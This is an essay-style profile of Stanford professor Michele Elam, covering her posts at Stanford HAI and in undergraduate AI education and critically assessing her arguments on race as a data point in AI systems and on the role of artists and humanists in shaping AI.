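# Michele Elam at Stanford HAI and the case for the humanities in AI

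## Elam's post, programs and teaching at Stanford

Michele Elam is a professor of English at Stanford University who studies race in American literature and, more recently, race and the arts in relation to artificial intelligence (AI). From December 2019 to November 2023 she was a faculty associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which works on AI research, education and policy. Since September 2025 she has helped lead Stanford's work on AI in undergraduate teaching. Elam argues that artists and humanities scholars should help decide what AI systems are for, and that it is too late to bring them in to explain or decorate a finished product.

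Stanford launched the institute on March 18, 2019. Its first leaders were John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of the university, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, according to Conley's *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019). "Human-centered AI" means, roughly, AI that its makers design and judge by its effects on people, though people disagree a good deal about what that requires. The institute funds research, teaches students, executives and officials, runs a "boot camp" on AI for congressional policymakers, and publishes the AI Index, a yearly report on the field. By May 2026 it had a network of more than 400 scholars and had put $60 million into grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). That month the university merged it with a data science initiative,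 kept the HAI name, and left James Landay, a computer scientist and one of the founders, in charge.

Elam came to AI from literary criticism. Her Stanford HAI profile, *Michele Elam*, lists two books she wrote, *Race, Work, and Desire in American Literature, 1860–1930* (2003) and *The Souls of Mixed Folk* (2011), a study of mixed-race identity in politics and art. It also lists *The Cambridge Companion to James Baldwin* (2015), which she edited. She has directed Stanford's program in African and African American Studies and is a "race and technology affiliate" of its Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity.

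She also has a personal reason to care about what happens to images of people. According to Morrison's Stanford profile, *Artful intelligence*, Elam was an untenured professor at another university when she signed a waiver for a photographer taking her picture for a department website. Two years later, her father-in-law saw her face on the side of a Boston bus, in an advertisement that presented her as a student who did not speak English. The photographer had sold the pictures to Getty Images, a stock photo agency. Elam later found her image in advertisements for stocks and bonds and for a school for card dealers, and discovered that someone had digitally altered her skin tone to suit advertisers. A marketing executive told her that a "racially ambiguous" look sold products.

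### Associate director, 2019–2023

*HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (Stanford HAI, 2019) announced Elam's appointment on December 1, 2019, along with that of Daniel Ho, a law professor who studies regulation and how government agencies use technology. Associate directors were to draw in faculty and students from across the university, help develop and carry out the institute's research and programs, and deal with civil society, government and industry in their own areas. Stanford HAI (2023) later described the job as helping to manage the institute's strategic direction, leading events, and making time for journalists and policymakers.

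Of the two newcomers, Ho was to build up HAI's dealings with policymakers and governments, while Elam was to widen its engagement with literature, film, theater and the visual arts, particularly on questions of equity. Elam said in a statement at the time that "storytelling impacts, implicitly or explicitly, everything from product design to public policy", and that she wanted to use the study of the arts to advance the institute's understanding of the "human" in human-centered AI. She meant both art that engages with AI and art that AI systems generate.

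Elam's term as associate director ended in the autumn of 2023, after a little under four years. On November 7, Stanford HAI named three new associate directors for three-year terms and made Elam, Ho and the political scientist Rob Reich senior fellows. An undated American Academy of Arts and Sciences biography, *Michele Elam*, still lists her in the old post, which has caused some confusion about how long she held it.

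In its farewell to the three, HAI credited Ho with research that took a national AI research resource, a plan for public AI research infrastructure, from a concept to a proposal before Congress. It credited Elam with a symposium on AI and art, helping to build a series of arts and technology salons, and an undergraduate course that drew students from computer science, the arts and English. The difference in their assignments partly explains the difference in results. Ho's had an obvious recipient in a legislature that considers proposals, while Elam's had none because many of the people who decide what AI products do are at companies, and a university institute has no authority over them.

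The arts were still represented in the institute's leadership after Elam left it, since one of the three successors was Ge Wang, a professor of music who designs software instruments and founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra. As of November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* still lists Wang as one of twelve faculty associate directors, and Ho and Reich are again among them. Elam remains only a senior fellow, and no literary scholar has replaced her in the leadership.

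### The salon and the symposium

The salon began with a public showcase on March 6 and 7, 2021, which people could attend online. According to Stanford HAI's *Arts+Tech Showcase* (2021), Elam and Camille Utterback, a professor of art, moderated the event and organized it with Michael Rau, who teaches theater. Thirteen people working in theater, film, sculpture and other media took part. They included Catie Cuan, a choreographer who dances with industrial robots; Rashaad Newsome, HAI's visiting artist; and Amelia Winger-Bearskin, whose work includes building Indigenous ethics into computer code.

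The salons that followed were meant to be a regular practice more than an event. In Stanford HAI's *Bridging the Arts and Technology at Stanford* (2021), Elam contrasted the plan with the usual artist's residency, in which an institution brings in artists for color and will "tuck them into a corner with some paintings on the wall." She wanted exchanges that took time. At each salon, faculty members, visiting artists and students would show their work and discuss it with others at Stanford doing similar work. Utterback gave a practical reason for the salons, which was that these people sit in different departments and have trouble finding one another. They could trade advice and technical help, and Elam hoped they would form a community.

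The first regular meeting lasted an hour, on the evening of April 14, 2021. It is unclear how often the group met after that. Stanford HAI's *Art + Tech* (2021) calls the salon "monthly" in its title but "quarterly" in its description, and Morrison also describes it as quarterly. It was still running in January 2023, when the artists Lauren Lee McCarthy and Anicka Yi came as guests (Stanford HAI, *Art + Tech Salon with Visiting Artists Lauren Lee McCarthy and Anicka Yi*, 2023). The salon mostly served people who already worked across art and engineering. That is useful for a university to provide, but it falls short of including artists when a research group decides what to build.

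The symposium "Creativity in the Age of AI" came closer to that. It took place in Stanford's computer science building on May 24, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when illustrators were already losing work to image generators. Elam organized it with Landay and Vanessa Parli of HAI's staff. The university's arts office co-sponsored it, and the Doris Duke Foundation paid part of the cost. Stanford HAI's *Spring Symposium* (2023) set out two aims. One was to examine how AI was affecting the arts, including who owns a work, who gets paid, and what counts as good art. The other was to show that artists do more than react, because their ways of working can call into question the values AI developers take for granted.

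Stanford University's published agenda ran from nine in the morning until after six. Most sessions paired two speakers with a moderator for about forty minutes. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson appeared with the software artist Scott Draves, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, discussed aesthetic value with the artist Golan Levin. The afternoon, under the heading "The 'Human' at the Center of Human-Centered AI", covered robots and choreography, music, and disability. Elam moderated the session on disability activism and the arts and co-moderated the closing discussion with Landay.

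The sharpest complaint of the day came from Steven Zapata, a professional illustrator. Morrison recounts him describing how hard it had become to find work when clients could turn to image generators such as DALL-E, which companies had trained on his art without credit, consent or compensation. Elam thinks that both new and established technologists need to hear such complaints. But Zapata shared the panel with Rebecca Blake, another advocate for artists, and the moderator was Russ Altman, a Stanford bioengineer, so nobody from a company that makes image generators had to answer him there. The companies had also already gathered their data, so Zapata was objecting to a decision that others had made without him, a position Elam says artists should not be in.

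### What students do in the courses

Elam's teaching on AI started with a pilot class, AI+Activism+Art, which she designed and taught online in the spring of 2021. Stanford HAI's *Inside the Classroom* (2021) gives the fullest account of it. Students came from computer science, art, English, race and ethnicity studies, and Symbolic Systems, a Stanford major that combines computing with the study of the mind and language. Over one quarter they heard visiting artists and technologists, held discussions, and finished with a scholarly paper or a creative project. The class drew on feminist, decolonial and race studies. Students looked at stories about technology in art and media, and at how those stories affect people's sense of themselves and their understanding of institutions such as health care, finance and the courts. One of Elam's discussion questions was "What is intelligence and why are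 we asking?"

Besides artists, the visitors included Mutale Nkonde, a racial justice activist who talked about working with Amnesty International to ban facial recognition. Legacy Russell, an author and curator, spoke on art that mixes the internet, performance and activism. Ge Wang presented musical instruments and systems that involve both people and AI.

One final project gives a good idea of the course. Isabelle Lee, a computer science student, made a podcast about microphones of the 1960s, which engineers had designed to reproduce male voices accurately. The microphones distorted women's voices, making them sound shrill and less authoritative. This could have happened without anyone intending it, simply because of whose voices the engineers chose to test with. People who heard only the recordings could easily have thought the women themselves were shrill. A student who understands this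 about a microphone can also ask whom a speech recognizer or a hiring tool was tested on.

It is unclear whether students go on to ask it at work. HAI interviewed three of them for its own website, and all three were enthusiastic. Lee said the course had reassured her that she could connect the arts and computer science. Maddie Pilchard, an art student who had worked in information technology, said she used to think of AI as "a scary, dystopian thing" and now saw it as a creative tool. The interviews are good evidence that students liked the class and changed their minds about some things, but they don't show what the students later built. The students seem to have recognized the difficulty of applying the course at work. Elam told Morrison that they want to know what this looks like when they turn up as "lowly interns at Apple or Google" and start talking about ethical design.

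Elam wanted to keep offering the class, and HAI planned to make it part of a track in Symbolic Systems from the following academic year. She was due to teach it again with Utterback in spring 2022. Its title has varied, and Stanford HAI now lists two undergraduate courses, "AI + Arts" and "Black Mirror: AI Activism". In the second, students step back from the discipline they are learning and try others, which Elam expects to be uncomfortable. A version for Sophomore College, a Stanford program for second-year students, is called "Black Mirror: AI, Art, Social Action". In March 2026 *The Stanford Daily*, the student newspaper, printed *Litany* (2026), a poem Grace Liang originally wrote for that class.

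### AI in undergraduate teaching since 2025

On September 1, 2025, Elam began a three-year term as a senior associate vice provost for undergraduate education, responsible for AI. Stanford University's *Faculty appointed to VPUE leadership roles* lists her main task as co-leading AI Meets Education at Stanford (AIMES) with Cassandra Volpe Horii, the director of the university's Center for Teaching and Learning. AIMES helps instructors decide how to respond to generative AI, software that produces text and images on request, including whether to refuse to use it. The center's *AI Meets Education at Stanford* describes the effort as specific to teaching at Stanford and complementary to projects on AI research and policy in the wider world. The post thus gives Elam more administrative authority than she had at HAI, but that authority affects how people at one university use AI products and has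 little effect on how companies design them.

The first result was a library of examples from Stanford courses, four of which appear in Stanford University's *How Stanford educators are bringing AI into the classroom* (2025). Shay Brawn, who teaches writing, lets students use AI to find sources and correct grammar but not to write any part of an assignment. Morehshin Allahyari, an artist, draws up an agreement on AI tools with each class. Cynthia Bailey, a computer scientist, has students write legislative recommendations as if they worked for a member of Congress. She allows some use of AI to digest long documents because real staff members use it too. Etchemendy, the co-founder of HAI, asks his philosophy students not to use language models in their writing at all, and warns them that by the end of the course he will know them well enough to tell if they have.

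These examples show what thoughtful teachers do, but they don't measure what works. Elam acknowledged the gap in the same article, describing "wildly conflicting information" about AI's possibilities and harms. She said AIMES would become a source of properly vetted research on AI and education.

In April 2026, AIMES and a Stanford center for research on learning opened a competition for $1 million in seed grants at the request of the university's president and provost, according to Stanford University's *Info Sessions*. Stanford University's *Stanford announces $1 million in seed grants* (2026) sets out the terms. Faculty and lecturers can apply for up to $100,000 to develop or revise courses that deal with AI, whether or not the students use it. Grants of up to $50,000 pay for trying out new teaching approaches, and these projects must test whether students learn more, which the library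 of examples does not do. Commissions and prizes of up to $3,000 go to "thought leadership" on critical issues in AI and education.

Elam's influence is easiest to see in this last category. It is open to staff and students as well as faculty, and she said she wanted people "beyond 'experts'" who have their own knowledge and experience to offer. Applicants may submit essays, policy briefs, visual art or performance, so a dance about AI in the classroom counts as a contribution to the same debate as a policy brief. But a prize for such a piece is at most three percent of the largest course grant.

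Elam's book on race and AI, *Race Making in the Age of AI*, does not seem to be out yet. Stanford University called it her "most recent book" when it announced the vice provost's appointments, but Stanford HAI calls it a "book project" and lists no publisher or year for it, though it lists both for each of her earlier books. For now, her account of the subject is in her essays and interviews.

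## Race as a social process, and what follows for AI policy

In two essays, *Signs Taken for Wonders* (*Daedalus*, 2022) and *Digital Griots, Wampum Codes, and Choreo-Robotics* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2024), Elam argues that people create racial categories and change them to suit social purposes, but AI systems store those categories as if they were fixed physical traits. In her view, collecting more detailed data doesn't help, because it only adds more traits to the list. She concludes that the problem is cultural and political, and that better engineering will not solve it.

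### Racial formation

The argument starts from the sociological theory of "racial formation", Michael Omi and Howard Winant's term for the social and historical process by which people create racial categories, live in them, change them and destroy them. On this view, race is real because of what people and institutions do with it. Elam gives everyday examples, such as a white person asking to touch a Black person's hair, or the films and novels from which people learn what to think about race. Governments take part too. Between 1850 and 1930, the US census had categories for "mulattoes", "Hindoos" and a "Mexican race", all of which it has since dropped or redefined without any change in people's ancestry.

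Elam concludes that the useful question about a racial category is what people use it for. She adds that this is not a case for colorblindness. A category that people invented can still affect who gets a mortgage. This first step, which social scientists widely accept, is the most secure part of the argument.

### Race as a data point

Software usually needs race to be something simpler than a social process. Before a system can sort people by race, someone has to list the categories and assign one to each person. Race then becomes a value in a column, like height, which is what Elam means by treating race as a data point.

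The practice causes problems even in research that aims to reduce bias. Elam describes a 2022 talk at Stanford HAI by Juan Banda, who combined older patients' self-reported race with other medical information. Some patients identified with several races or gave different answers at different times, and aging also changed the data. As a result, Elam says, such assessments excluded up to 20 percent of the data. This presumably removed some of the people who fit the categories worst from a study meant to include them.

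Elam also objects to what she calls "algorithmic ahistoricity," the habit of treating training data as a neutral record of events when history has shaped the data. Even when every record is dated, the people using the data may never ask why the records came out as they did. A system trained on such data projects people's past treatment into their future, and when courts or employers act on its predictions, they help make them come true. Her examples are software that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend, and the use of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 to rank résumés.

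These two faults are different, though Elam tends to conflate them. A program that offers a menu of racial types treats race as a trait, however good its training data are. But even a program that never receives anyone's race can reproduce the effects of racism from old records. The difference matters when someone tries to fix the system, as a case from health care will show.

### Ethnicity Estimate and Generated Photos

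Elam uses trivial products as her main examples because, she argues, people rarely examine software that looks harmless. Ethnicity Estimate, a feature of the Gradient app, is supposed to work out a person's ethnic heritage from their face. When Edric Zeng, a student of Elam's who is Korean and Chinese, tried it, the result was 37 percent British, 32 percent Ecuadorian, 24 percent Serb and 7 percent Swede.

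Elam's objection would apply even if the app had answered correctly. British and Ecuadorian are nationalities, which people of any ancestry can hold, and the percentages revive the old practice of defining people by fractions of "blood". An engineer could fairly attribute the wrong answer to a bad app. One screenshot doesn't establish an error rate, and a better model might well have returned Korean and Chinese.

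In Elam's account, how other people treat a person is a large part of what race is, and the app's number doesn't measure how people treat Zeng. The app's makers could still defend the number as a guess about ancestry, arguing that "British" is shorthand for having ancestors from Britain, which is a real fact about a person, and that a face gives some evidence of it.

Generated Photos sells portraits of people who don't exist. Its customers can use the faces without worrying about copyright or royalties, but Elam says such companies trained their systems on real people's images without consent or payment. When she wrote about it in 2022, customers could set a face's age, hair length, eye color and emotion, and choose its race from a menu of Asian, African American, Black, Latino and European/white. By 2024 the company also offered an "ethnic" menu with an option for an epicanthic fold, which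 is skin that covers the inner corner of the eye.

Skin tone came from a color chart. Scientists in the first half of the twentieth century used one such chart, the 36-shade von Luschan scale, to sort people into races, and dermatologists still use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. Elam argues that "light" and "dark" are social judgments as well as shades. Some African American social institutions once applied a "paper bag test", admitting people whose skin was lighter than the bag, so someone had to choose the bag's color as the limit of "light".

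Picking a face from a software menu is not obviously worse than what advertisers already did with human models. Somebody altered Elam's skin tone in a stock photograph years before this software existed. The software makes the practice faster and cheaper, and it removes the human model, whom advertisers had to pay and who could object.

Elam at first considered the menus a form of AI eugenics. She dropped that description in 2024 because eugenicists ranked people, whereas the menus present every type as an equal option. She now sees in them a subtler and "more insidious" discrimination. If race is only a matter of the customer's taste, nothing prompts the customer to ask why one face seems more professional than another.

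The revised view is better, but a story in the same essay shows how the ranking can come back. Debra L. Lee, the former head of the television company BET, told a conference in March 2024 about an AI consultant who had advised a corporate board on advertising. He demonstrated how quickly the software could replace the model in an ad with one of another race. If the company wanted to go "exotic", he said, it could replace the white woman with a Black one. Lee objected on the spot. The consultant had treated the white woman as the standard, even though the software presented the two women as interchangeable.

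### "Safety", "risk" and "impact"

Elam thinks the vocabulary of AI policy makes these problems harder to see. In her reading, "safety" usually means minimizing harm or death, which she calls "a low bar indeed". A lending program can meet that standard and still unjustly deny people loans.

The term "risk" comes from banking and insurance, and Elam thinks it still reflects their outlook. Her example is the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US agency that rated nonwhite neighborhoods as riskier investments than white suburbs. Lenders considered this good business. She argues that when a company today treats racial bias as a "risk", it mostly asks whether the bias could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation, and so puts its own protection ahead of the public's.

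That is a fair description of some companies, but it depends on whose risk they mean. In the European Union's AI Act, which Elam also cites, "risk" refers to dangers to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Fear of lawsuits also has some value, because anti-discrimination law works partly by making discrimination expensive. A company that cares only about its own liability will behave better where that liability is large.

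Elam objects to the word "impact" for two reasons. Calling a community "impacted" leaves out who did the impacting and casts its members as grateful recipients of "access" to technology. As counterexamples, she offers three artists who make technology themselves. Talk of impact also encourages funders to value only what they can count, so they treat race as a number on a chart and progress as more executives or computer science students of particular races.

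### Effective altruism and giving to the arts

Elam attributes this way of thinking partly to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, but her sources don't support this claim.

In a footnote, Elam writes that Peter Singer, the philosopher she names as the movement's founder, thought funding the arts was immoral because the arts "had no beneficial impact". She cites two articles. Boyer, in *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives*, reports only that Singer doesn't think art museums are good choices for donations. Dobrzynski (2013), in *Peter Singer Says*, quotes a passage in which Singer assumes art has a benefit and tries to measure it.

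The passage compares two uses of $100,000. A charity that fights trachoma, an infectious eye disease, could use it to spare 1,000 people, at $100 each, 15 years of poor vision followed by 15 years of blindness. A museum could put it toward a new $50 million wing that will receive 50 million visits over 50 years. The gift would pay for 1/500 of the wing, so the donor could take credit for improving 100,000 visits. The choice is therefore between saving one person's sight and improving 100 museum visits.

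This is an argument about priorities. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer holds that people should give until giving more would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as the harm they could prevent. He called arts philanthropy "morally dubious", so Elam's "immoral" comes close to describing his conclusion. But when asked about the phrase in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *A Call to Aid the World's Poor* (2009), Singer said that arts funding was "nice" and that he wasn't against it if there were no more pressing priorities. In *The logic of effective altruism*, Singer (2015) wrote that the money two New York museums spent on expansion would have done more good restoring people's sight. He added that he wasn't suggesting the museums should have spent it that way, since donors had given it for another purpose.

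Dobrzynski's better objection is that nobody can fully quantify the benefits of visiting a museum. She recalls that cost-benefit studies always went against environmental rules when economists had no way to value clean air, and that economists later developed crude measures that were better than nothing. Singer's figures may undervalue art in the same way.

*When, exactly, should we prioritize the arts over saving lives?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that saving a child's life through malaria prevention costs about $5,000. Its author thinks anyone who wants to move money from malaria prevention to the arts should openly accept that more children will die, and considers it even more important to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That priority doesn't fit Elam's picture of effective altruism as reliant on randomized trials, since nobody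 can run a trial on human extinction.

Elam also says that these philanthropists believe in the "blessings of scale", which she describes as an economics term borrowed by charity and technology. Her source is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Gwern uses the phrase to mean that neural networks learn better, and solve problems they previously couldn't, when they are larger and trained on more data with more computing power. The essay contains no theory of charitable giving. Singer's comparison doesn't depend on scale, because it gives the same result for a donor with $100 as for one with $100,000.

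### What Elam has proposed to government

The essays contain few policy proposals, but a document Elam wrote with Rob Reich contains many. In October 2021 the White House science office asked for comments on biometric technologies, which identify people or analyze their behavior from their bodies. Its leaders had also called for a bill of rights for an AI-powered world. Elam and Reich (2022) replied in *Stanford HAI Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* with six principles on democratic values and human rights, nondiscrimination, transparency, the role of civil society, accountability and public education. They submitted the comment on behalf of HAI, but with a disclaimer that the views are their own.

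Most of the proposals are conventional regulation. Developers would keep records of their training data and any bias they found. Companies would have to explain automated decisions, and outside auditors would get access to data and source code. Governments would have to consult community groups when writing AI rules. People who report biased algorithms could also receive rewards, like those companies already pay for reports of security flaws.

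Elam and Reich draw on her argument when they discuss facial recognition, which performed worst on Black women's faces. They write that discrimination is "not just a problem of data or solving accuracy", because some groups already face too much surveillance. Better accuracy would prevent some false matches, but it would also make the technology more effective for monitoring those groups.

Yet the comment also asks the government to "define and quantify" a fair outcome. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as riskier. ProPublica objected to these unequal errors, and the developers defended the program on the grounds that its predictions were equally accurate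 for both groups. Choosing between those standards is a political decision, as Elam would expect, but nobody could have seen the choice without data on race.

The White House published its nonbinding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. It is unclear what Elam and Reich contributed to it.

Elam is also one of ten principal authors of *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* (Djanegara, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper that HAI produced with the organization Black in AI for the Congressional Black Caucus. A passage headed "How do computers see race?" restates her argument and credits her. Other parts of the paper are more favorable to using data and counting people by race. Djanegara and colleagues call diverse training data "crucial" for medical imaging to work equally well for all racial groups. They also report that Black workers made up 2.5 percent of Google's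 workforce in 2018, and that about 4 percent of new computer science graduates in North America in 2021 were Black.

In an essay of the same year, Elam complained about people who measure progress by "body counts in the C-suite" and by enrollment in computer science. The paper has ten authors, and it is unclear who wrote which part. The two positions are compatible if a count is used only to show that people are missing and somebody then asks why. The paper does address the reasons, mentioning hiring practices, harassment and unfair pay.

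### The objection from measurement

The main difficulty for Elam is that nobody can show that a system treats Black people worse without some way of knowing who is Black. Djanegara and colleagues give the example of a program that health insurers used to choose which patients should get extra care. The program did not take race as an input, but it still underestimated the needs of Black patients. Researchers found that Black patients were sicker than other patients with the same score.

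This happened because the program used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and the health system had historically spent more on white patients. If it had used the frequency and severity of chronic illness instead, it would have flagged more than twice as many Black patients for early help.

The program treated old spending records as a neutral measure of sickness, which makes it a very clear example of algorithmic ahistoricity for Elam. But leaving race out only made the problem harder to see, so omission is not a cure for treating race as a data point. The researchers found the problem by sorting patients into Black and white, and the remedy they identified was technical.

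Elam also relies on this kind of evidence. To show bias in GPT-3.5's ranking of résumés, she cites a March 2024 Bloomberg investigation that used names people associate with particular groups as a proxy for race and sex. A name is a very crude proxy, but it works in this test because a recruiter reading a résumé often has few other clues to either. The test measures how the model responds to a signal of race, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what race the applicant "really" is. This use of racial categories fits well with racial formation.

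Elam accepts much of this. In both essays she notes that the US government uses census categories to distribute money and document civil rights violations, and in 2022 she wrote that the issue was not "ending all uses of racial categorization". She accepts such uses if those who collect the data treat them as a guide to broad trends and not as a record of inherent types. She also warns about misuse. Census Bureau researchers found that some Spanish speakers were wary of the 2020 census because they feared that their answers would reach immigration enforcement. People therefore have reason to care who holds the data, even if statisticians define the categories carefully.

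Morrison reports a milder version of Elam's view, in which the problem isn't *just* technical. The evidence fits this version better than the claim in Elam's 2022 essay that no technological advance "in any near or far future" could solve the problem. Engineers can reduce unequal error rates and replace a bad proxy, which is a large part of the problem for a patient who would otherwise miss out on care. But they can't settle by technical means whether anyone should sort people by race for a given purpose, or who should be allowed to use the results. For example, making an Ethnicity Estimate more accurate wouldn't explain why anyone should want one.

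The health care case also suggests that engineers need knowledge from people outside their field. To find the fault, someone had to suspect that spending was a poor measure of sickness, which takes some knowledge of how American medicine has treated Black patients. A historian could have supplied that knowledge, but so could a doctor or an economist.

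## Why Elam wants artists and humanists to shape AI

Elam argues that artists and humanities scholars should help build AI from the start, as the engineers' equals, because art changes how the public and designers imagine technology, and because art and literature hold knowledge that technical training doesn't supply. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and someone could accept both reasons without agreeing that artists belong on every project.

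### How fiction reaches designers

Elam's clearest example of art's influence is *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. In January 2020 Adam Mosseri, then the head of Instagram, told *The New York Times* that an episode had partly informed his policy of removing public "likes". Elam notes that Mosseri was worried about the effects of Instagram acting as an "approval arbiter".

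Few works of art have influenced such a widely used product. But Mosseri said only that the episode was part of his reasoning, and the policy concerned a feature of a social network, not an AI system. The example also suggests that artists don't need to work at a company to influence its products, since the writers of *Black Mirror* didn't work at Instagram. They couldn't affect the original design from outside, though. Instagram had displayed likes for years before Mosseri reconsidered, which supports Elam's view that artists usually arrive too late.

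### What artists and writers know

Elam says that much AI research aims at a "view from nowhere", a phrase she takes from Alison Adam, a scholar of gender and technology. It means trying to build systems that reason free of any social context. A novel can instead show one event from several people's positions. According to Morrison, Elam thinks the best fiction makes readers stop, reflect and go back over what they have read.

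One of Elam's examples is Fran Ross's *Oreo* (1974), a satirical novel with a mock color chart for skin. She prints this chart alongside real ones that scientists and dermatologists have used. Laughing at Ross's chart might make a designer hesitate before adding a skin color menu to a face generator, which no accuracy test would do. However, the satire doesn't give dermatologists an alternative to the real charts.

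Some artists build what they know into AI systems. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, describe how Anna Ridler took thousands of photographs of tulips over three months, labeled them by hand, and used them to train an image generator. For *Not the Only One*, a talking sculpture, Stephanie Dinkins trained the language software on oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece. The builders of a large language model can't interview everyone whose writing they use, but these works make it obvious that somebody chose the data and the labels.

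### The exchange with Stark and Crawford

In 2019 Luke Stark and Kate Crawford, who study the politics of AI, argued that artists should have a central place in debates about data ethics. They also wrote that art critics' ability to judge art made with data, and its ethical problems, "may be limited" until critics engage more deeply with its technical side. Some artists seemed to see the ethics of their own work more clearly when they were close to computer science.

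Elam agrees that more education is usually good, but she objects to expecting only one side to learn about the other. She wants engineers and data scientists to study aesthetics and artistic practice, and to know at least something about feminist, queer, decolonial, disability and race studies. Otherwise, she argues, technical training becomes a condition for having a legitimate say about AI, which is "a kind of subtle gatekeeping". The one-sided expectation also leaves artists to translate between the fields. People assume artists have the time and money for this, and that technologists are busy with something more important.

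Elam is right about who does the extra work, but she applies what Stark and Crawford wrote too broadly. The passages she quotes are about artists who make art with data and critics who assess it. A critic who doesn't know how an artist made a work can easily misjudge it, but it doesn't follow that people need a computer science course before they can object to facial recognition.

Raley and Rhee, who edited the journal issue containing Elam's main essay on literature and AI, partly agree with Stark and Crawford. They think humanists who study AI need technical literacy, down to function calls and code repositories, as well as historical and sociocultural literacy. The artists Elam most admires also tend to have technical skills. Catie Cuan, for example, has a PhD in mechanical engineering from Stanford.

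### Asking AI to serve the arts

Elam asks how AI could best serve the arts and humanities, and through them "the fullness of human expression and experience". Debates about AI and work often focus instead on whether it will replace people or make them more productive. Stanford HAI reports that she calls the goal of making AI and the arts benefit each other "artful intelligence".

Elam approaches this question through the American historian Henry Adams, who wrote about seeing forty-foot electric generators at the 1900 world's fair in Paris. Adams admired them so much that he compared his feeling to the early Christians' feeling for the Cross. His friend Langley ignored every exhibit that didn't show a new application of force, starting with all of the art. Elam thinks people repeat Langley's mistake when they treat technology as the main measure of human progress.

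Her question changes how one would judge a product. A program that drafts a hundred film scripts in an hour is impressive if the aim is output, but if the aim is expression, the test is whether anybody writes a better film with it. This is a poor standard for AI as a whole, though, because hospitals have good reasons to buy diagnostic software that have nothing to do with the arts.

### Friction, duration and liveness

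In her 2024 essay, Elam names three values that she finds in art but not in the technology industry. She illustrates them with the work of three artist-technologists, who build or alter technical systems as part of their art.

Friction is the quality of art that makes people stop, reflect and disagree. Commercial designers usually try to remove it so that customers can use a product without pausing. Rashaad Newsome, a visiting artist at HAI, built friction into Being, a digital humanoid whose head he based on a mask of the Chokwe people of Congo. He trained it on African American Vernacular English and on vogue, a dance form from Black queer culture. When an audience member asks Being a dull question, it may turn away. Elam sees this refusal as a rejection of the idea, rooted in slavery, that robots exist to serve.

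Newsome designed Being to disobey, so it is still doing what its maker wants when it ignores the audience. The audience may still notice how much they expected it to serve them. Whether friction is good depends on what people need at the time. Newsome has also released a version of Being as a therapy app for Black people dealing with the trauma of everyday racism, and friction would have to work differently there, since a therapy app shouldn't ignore someone in distress.

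Duration means giving a process the time it needs and judging it over a longer period than a product cycle. Amelia Winger-Bearskin, an artist of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, thinks people who make technology should acknowledge what they owe to the seven generations before them and create something of value for the seven after. If a generation is 25 years, that is 175 years in each direction. Elam says the industry looks ten, twenty or fifty years ahead.

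Winger-Bearskin calls her approach "wampum codes", after the shell beads that the Haudenosaunee exchanged. To prevent misuse, she builds what she calls code dependencies into the design, so that policy becomes part of the software. In programming, a dependency is software that another program needs to run. Her worked example is a program for a no-kill cat shelter. Of the three artists' ideas, this would be the easiest for a software team to try, but anyone who can copy and edit the code can probably remove the dependencies.

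Elam also repeats Winger-Bearskin's claim that wampum was a precursor of blockchain, a way of keeping shared records without a central authority. Winger-Bearskin is Elam's only source for the claim. Wampum and blockchain may well be similar in some respects, but that doesn't show that blockchain's designers borrowed from wampum.

Liveness is the experience of being physically present with others in real time, including with robots. Cuan, a choreographer and engineer, dances with an industrial robot arm for up to eight hours. Elam says these performances restore a "human-centric pace" to technology, though dancing that long with a machine that doesn't get tired seems at odds with a human pace. More convincingly, Cuan herself points out that many devices restrict how people move, as a small keyboard does, and that the way robots move around people raises "deeply choreographic questions." This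 is good evidence that artists know things engineers need, because a robot that works near people has to move in ways they can anticipate, and a choreographer has spent years studying how people read movement.

Elam doesn't report that any of these works changed how someone else builds AI. The artists changed the systems they made themselves, which at least proves other designs are possible. She answers that art's influence may be "distributed and realized only over time". That is true of a lot of art, but it makes the claim very hard to test, because a lack of results can always mean not enough time has passed.

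### "Poetry Will Not Optimize"

Elam discusses literature at more length in "Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?", published in the journal *American Literature* in June 2023. A short piece with almost the same title had come out that March in Stanford HAI's *Generative AI*, a collection in which scholars predicted how the technology would affect their fields. The journal essay's working title was "GPT-3 in 'Still I Rise!': Why AI Needs Humanists", a reference to Maya Angelou's poem in which a Black woman answers a history of slavery and contempt.

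GPT-3 is now an old model. Raley and Rhee note that their journal issue reflects the situation before August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Bad verse from GPT-3 is therefore weak evidence about what current models can write.

Elam's concept of algorithmic ahistoricity, which she defines most fully in this essay, applies even when the verse is good. It suggests that a program can reproduce Angelou's rhythm and refrain while treating the history behind them as more text to imitate. Current models have enough information to explain that history in detail, but Angelou wrote as someone who had lived with its effects. Readers can reasonably disagree about how much that difference matters to the poem itself.

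The poet Lillian-Yvonne Bertram ran a related experiment for the book *A Black Story May Contain Sensitive Content*. According to *The Limits of Artificially Intelligent Poetry* in the Cleveland Review of Books, Bertram compared the standard GPT-3 with Warpland, a version Bertram had trained on the works of Gwendolyn Brooks, to explore the models' biases and "imaginative limits". Such a comparison is more informative than one poor imitation because it can show how the output changes when an artist chooses the training data.

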